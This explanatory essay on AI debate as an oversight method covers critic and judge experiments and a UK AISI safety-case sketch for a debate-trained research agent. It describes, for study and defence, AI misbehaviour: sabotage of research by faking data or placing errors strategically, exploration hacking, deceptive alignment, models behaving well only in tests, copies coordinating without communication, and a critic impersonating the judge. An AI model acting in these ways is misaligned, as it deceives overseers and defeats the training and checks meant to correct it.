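Criticism improves verdicts for some pairs of debater and judge but not others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this without training either model. A strong model proposed an answer, a copy of that model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract coloured-grid puzzles. The table compares these debates with arguments from the proposer alone. The score, from 0 to 100, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

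| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked much less after hearing from the critic, treating its opinion as evidence in itself. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs also had the most capable models.

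Most of the benefit came from catching wrong answers. In the successful pairs, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Reinforcement learning instead led the Qwen critic's judge to reject more and more correct answers. The critics that Elasky and colleagues studied were free to agree and were not rewarded for objecting, so an objection was itself evidence of a mistake. When a critic objects to everything, the fact that it objects is no longer evidence of a mistake, and the judge can learn only from the particular flaw that the critic names.

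The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained with an answer key could recognise correct solutions long before it could convince the judge of the right verdict. A similar obstacle may have slowed it, since knowing more than the judge is not enough if the judge does not respond to good arguments.

People may be more responsive to debate than weaker AI judges are. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reading a debate about an unfamiliar scientific topic raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. None of these debaters had trained against their judges. The variation still suggests that developers should test each judge before using it to provide rewards, because success with Flash Lite may not carry over to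 another model.

### Whether the critic has to learn too

A frozen critic would take less compute than one that learns alongside Alice, and it could not learn to hack the judge. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training with a frozen critic worked no better than training without a critic.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, reached a different conclusion in 2026. In place of training, its researchers used best-of-N selection, which takes less compute. This method generates many outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and a weaker Qwen model scored each combination. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the critic picked the most damaging of several critiques and the proposer picked the solution that held up best against them.

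The calculation needs no further sampling. If a player draws n outputs from a pool of N, with replacement, the output ranked k from the bottom is the best of the draw with probability (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ. In a pool of 50, the top output is selected 18% of the time with ten draws and 2% with one. Raising n therefore acts like stronger training pressure, and the researchers could vary it separately for each player.

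On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this. But selecting the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further gain on programming problems, grid puzzles or formal mathematical proofs. A round of rebuttals helped with the programs and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs. The estimates were noisy and covered 28 questions, so they don't rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

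The two findings can plausibly be reconciled. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together form a fixed scoring system. Choosing the best of ten ordinary solutions puts only limited pressure on that system and treats each question separately. Reinforcement learning can gradually build up behaviour that is rare at first, such as impersonating the judge, and apply it to every question. Only a critic that is still learning can adapt to such a trick. This explanation remains tentative because Arcadia Alignment has yet to compare its method with full training runs, and Google DeepMind's test of frozen critics was only preliminary.

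Trained critics also outperformed fixed ones in *RLAC* (2025), where a critic names a likely error in a piece of text or code and an external checker tests whether the error is real. The Qwen critic failed because it was rewarded for inventing flaws, and the checker removes that reward. But the method needs a reliable way to check each claim, which many open-ended tasks lack.

In the image game, a program calculated the players' moves rather than learning them, so the results give an idea of how much an opponent can achieve when learning is not the obstacle. Against a frozen judge, a lone persuader chose the right class less often as its power to select evidence grew. Its accuracy fell by 3% to 23%, depending on the images. With an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly level, but even the best debate result was at most 2.9% better than that of a lone player choosing evidence at random. The opponent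 stopped the stronger player from exploiting the judge but added little else. Bob had a similar effect on Alice, doing much more to prevent a decline than to raise her peak.

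## A safety case that depends on reaching equilibrium

Kenton and colleagues could check their debaters' answers against an answer key. Developers who use debate on questions that nobody can answer independently will need another reason to trust the trained model. They can set out such reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and carmakers and healthcare providers have since adopted them.

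Buhl and colleagues, then at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), wrote a sketch of a safety case for a model trained by debate. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet. The model is an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is that the agent could sabotage the research, for example by faking data or reporting false conclusions.

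### The four claims

The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. Neither debater could gain more than a little by any change of policy, however large.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent answers at most a small share of questions wrongly.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment because training continues.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

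Each claim depends on the one before it. Claim 2 covers only equilibria, so it gives no error rate for a model whose training stopped elsewhere. Claim 3 is that a low error rate will not rise, and claim 4 starts from that low rate.

To support claim 2, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that lays out every possible argument and counterargument and has a person judge every line. They need to show that this procedure mostly gives true answers, and that debate at equilibrium gives nearly the same ones. The prover–estimator theorem is relevant to the second step. The first step fails if the judges make systematic mistakes, or if a debater can change a word's meaning between subclaims, which a judge who sees only one final claim would not notice. The answers must also be robust to small errors in the inputs, and the sketch contains no evidence yet that they are.

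For claim 3, developers keep running debates about the agent's answers and actions after deployment, and retrain the agent after every k debates. A model that behaved well only in training would then face the same rewards in deployment.

### How much harm a small error rate allows

If the agent is wrong once in 1,000 answers, it will make about ten errors in 10,000 answers. If the errors are independent, the chance that it makes none is about 1 in 22,000. The argument therefore covers only uses where a few errors are tolerable, which Buhl and colleagues call low-stakes. It would not cover an agent that could cause a disaster with one wrong action.

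The safety case assumes the worst about each error, as if the agent had picked the most harmful action it could get away with. Developers would then estimate how many bad actions a successful sabotage needs, and show that the agent cannot take that many in a single run. Suppose sabotage needs 30 bad actions and a run has 10,000 actions. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about 1 in 4 million. But errors with that average rate may not be independent. An agent that made 30 errors in a third of its runs and none in the rest would have the same average, and it could sabotage one run in three.

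In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI describes the worst case for safety as a capable model placing errors strategically. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for a model to spread a plan over several runs, though Buhl and colleagues note that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. They also propose that a separately trained checker debate each finished paper several times, and that developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

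With continued training, the sketch limits total harm over T decisions, compared with a fully aligned system, to at most an amount proportional to ρk√T + ρεT, where ρ is the most harm one decision can do and ε is the error rate at equilibrium. The first term covers the delay before retraining catches a change in behaviour. With k = 100 and T = 10,000, k√T is 10,000, so (ignoring the constant factor) the bound allows every decision to be as harmful as possible. Over a million decisions, the first term allows for 100,000 such decisions, or one in ten. With ε = 0.001, the second term allows for another 1,000. It keeps growing in proportion to T because retraining on an imperfect signal never removes the errors that the signal misses.

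### The evidence for reaching equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues divide claim 1 into three parts. First, some pair of models that developers could feasibly run must be at an approximate global equilibrium. A proof would support this part. Second, training must have converged to a local equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by a small change to its weights. The evidence would be that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. Third, the local equilibrium must also be an approximate global one.

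The third part of the argument, that training could find a global equilibrium in a reasonable time, is the weakest. The paper points out that algorithms solve Stackelberg games quickly when a table lists every strategy, but it calls this weak evidence because no table could list the strategies in a debate. It adds that debate might be slow to learn, because a model may know an answer from having seen many similar cases but be unable to turn that knowledge into a step-by-step argument.

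They then argue that the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, a debater might hold back a good counterargument that it does not want people to learn about. Buhl and colleagues say that ranking this obstacle above the others is "mostly a hunch", and they leave its evidence box blank. They also concede that they have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck at a local optimum, which is a more ordinary failure. A model might also manipulate its own weight updates, but they assume that their agent is not capable enough to do so.

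Ordinary training failure deserves more weight than the hunch gives it. Training missed better strategies for KataGo and for the losing bidders in second-price auctions, and neither case involved concealment.

The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Such a guarantee would cover innocent oversights as well as deliberate ones, and it would spare developers from having to define or detect scheming. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get one, and they call this a major gap. Their early ideas include:

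- training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring;
- letting a trusted model make many attempts, to see whether its best one beats the trained model;
- looking in the weights for signs that some extra training data would change the reward a great deal;
- deliberately building models that explore badly, to learn which countermeasures work;
- freezing Alice and training Bob further, to see whether her reward falls.

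In a version of the sketch written for an online forum, UK AISI adds that it strongly expects that developers will need new techniques for examining a network's internals.

### What flat reward curves can prove

A flat reward curve is the easiest evidence of equilibrium to collect, but also the weakest. If a model plays a symmetric zero-sum game against a copy of itself, its average reward is zero throughout training, however much it learns. In an asymmetric debate, the curve can also stay flat while both players improve, which is why Kenton and colleagues compared checkpoints.

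Even when neither player is improving, the curve does not show that they have reached a local equilibrium. Suppose Alice uses a better argument once in a million debates, and that using it every time would raise her average payoff by 0.5. By the softmax formula from the stag hunt, her gradient towards that argument is about 0.0000005, too small to distinguish from noise. She has about a 90% chance of never trying the argument in 100,000 debates.

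A reward curve can also stay flat because a model deliberately avoids exploring. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) showed this with models built to behave that way, which retained the ability that training was supposed to bring out. However, monitors could detect these particular models, and further fine-tuning on good examples undid the effect.

A real local equilibrium can be just as misleading. Suppose Alice wins 60% of debates and could adopt two new habits, a different kind of argument and a different way of presenting evidence. The first habit alone would lower her win rate to 50% and the second alone to 55%, but together they would raise it to 80%. If she adopts them independently with probabilities a and b, her win rate in percentage points is 60 − 10a − 5b + 35ab. Both slopes are negative at a = b = 0, so gradient ascent keeps her at 60%. If she raises both probabilities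 equally, she wins less than 60% of debates until each probability passes 3/7, or about 43%. Her reward curve is flat and every small change lowers her win rate, although adopting both habits would raise it by 20 points.

### What a failed search can prove

Freezing a player and training a new opponent against it is a stronger test, and it exposed the weaknesses in KataGo. Like any such estimate, it gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the best opponent found gains 0.2, exploitability is at least 0.2. If no opponent gains anything, the test shows only that exploitability is at least zero, which is true of every player.

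Repeated failures are still some evidence that exploitability is low, especially if the same search has found similar weaknesses in other models. But to derive an upper limit from a failure, developers would need to know how good the search is. If a theorem guaranteed that the search always finds at least half of the available gain, then a search that found 0.01 would prove that exploitability is at most 0.02. Nobody has such a theorem for training neural networks. A new opponent that starts from the same weights and learns by the same small steps may get stuck in the same place. The trusted model's attempts can likewise reveal a strategy that Alice missed, but they cannot show that there are no others.

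The test that Buhl and colleagues propose has another gap because it retrains only one player. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose Alice always throws rock and Bob always throws paper. Alice already gets the lowest possible payoff, so training Bob further cannot lower it, and she passes the test. Yet she could gain two points a round by switching to scissors. Similarly, if Alice is holding back her best arguments and Bob already beats her, training Bob further changes little. The test also has to retrain Alice, but if she avoided exploring in the original training, she may avoid it again.

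Prover–estimator debate needs a kind of equilibrium that complicates retraining Alice. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, Bob must respond nearly as well as possible to every strategy Alice could have committed to, including those she never used. A new Alice who beats the existing Bob may have won only because he hasn't been trained against her strategy. To find out whether her strategy is better, developers have to train Bob against it until he adapts, so each alternative Alice requires another round of training.

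### What a high payoff can prove

In prover–estimator debate, a payoff above a threshold implies that Alice is mostly right, but only if Bob is close to his best response. Developers must search for a better response to check this, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

The payoff test can still catch a local equilibrium that the other tests miss. The Alice stuck at 60% has a flat curve, but if the theory predicted about 80% at equilibrium, her low score would be a warning. The test works only when developers know a good honest argument exists. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether Alice has learned badly or the question has no argument that the protocol can reward.

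### Why UK AISI pursues guarantees of this kind

UK AISI argues that tests on current models may be too weak a basis for trusting much more capable ones, and that a full formal proof of a network's behaviour may be too hard to achieve. It is instead pursuing what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce a stated property if it gets enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. Developers would add separate evidence that a real training run has come close enough to that ideal.

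Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* describes this as a middle ground between testing and verification. The theorem would cover behaviour at equilibrium, and data from the training run would indicate whether the model had reached it. This separation makes the work easier to divide among researchers, because a theorist can improve the protocol without solving convergence, and a specialist in learning theory can work on convergence without studying debate.

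The agenda calls for ways of showing convergence, and UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists specific questions: whether learning theory can detect that a model is at a local minimum, and whether there is a learning rate for debate training that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. Pfau suggests disturbing a trained model's weights in carefully chosen directions to test whether its apparent convergence is robust, but says the field is "pretty far" from the results it would need.

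UK AISI would combine a guarantee with tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internals, because it does not expect the guarantee to be enough for a safety case on its own. The combined case could then be decent even if each argument had flaws. If three arguments each had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong 0.8% of the time. That chance could be as high as 20% if one cause would make all three wrong. A model's ability to tell when it is in training might be such a cause, because the model could explore selectively and also behave well in tests. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks how that ability would change the debate game, but leaves the question open.

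### Whether incentives determine what a network learns

Some researchers doubt that we can learn much about a trained network from an argument about incentives, even if the network earns as much reward as possible. According to UK AISI's own account of learning theory, training fixes a network's behaviour on a narrow set of inputs, and infinitely many functions agree on that set but differ elsewhere. The network's inductive biases, which come from factors such as its architecture and the order of its training data, determine which of these functions it learns. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the worst case, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and pursues other goals once people rely on it.

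A model can be at an approximate equilibrium and still get every question of a rare kind wrong. If that kind of question comes up once in a million debates and payoffs range from 0 to 1, answering it badly lowers the model's average payoff by at most a millionth of a point.

Buhl and colleagues reply with claims 3 and 4. If training continues on the questions that users ask, inputs that were rare in training become common in the data, and low stakes limit the damage in the meantime. This is a reasonable answer for gradual changes, but it does not help with an error that the judge cannot recognise or one that does its harm before the next update. They accept that claims 3 and 4 fail in high-stakes uses, and hope to extend the method by debating several candidate actions before the agent takes one. They also say that a proven error rate should in practice make people considerably more confident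 that the model is aligned in general, but they do not derive this from the theorem.

A commenter on the UK AISI agenda did not expect debate to work out but thought the smaller problems it raised would still be useful. A team member replied that the exercise had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the problem than before, and that this was encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable.

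Others object to safety cases themselves. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that in established industries, a safety case is supposed to collect evidence throughout a system's life. Engineers trust an aircraft because of the decisions they made throughout its design as well as its test flights. Feakins and colleagues complain that most safety cases for AI consider only a finished model just before release. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most safety cases, because its central argument is about how developers train the model.

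### Progress since 2025

The theory has advanced more than the evidence of convergence. The protocol behind the sketch now has a corrected theorem and a variant with a stronger guarantee. But neither Guan and Hou nor Kenton and colleagues provided an exploration guarantee or showed that their players had reached an equilibrium.

In June 2026 Irving, Pfau and others from UK AISI joined researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, to start a nonprofit called Resolution. In its founding statement, Resolution says that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach its safe equilibria, and lists reachable equilibria as a problem to solve with learning theory and game theory together. Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving.

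Two prominent researchers remain doubtful about the wider project. In an August 2026 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky told Irving that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence, and Irving strongly disagreed (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who helped propose the debate method in 2018, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

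Resolution also knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so it is pursuing several. It says asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It will prove guarantees that hold under assumptions about the training process, rather than aim for asymptotic guarantees for networks, and try to make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible. Developers who rely on such a theorem would still have to judge how well it applies to a network that only roughly meets its conditions.
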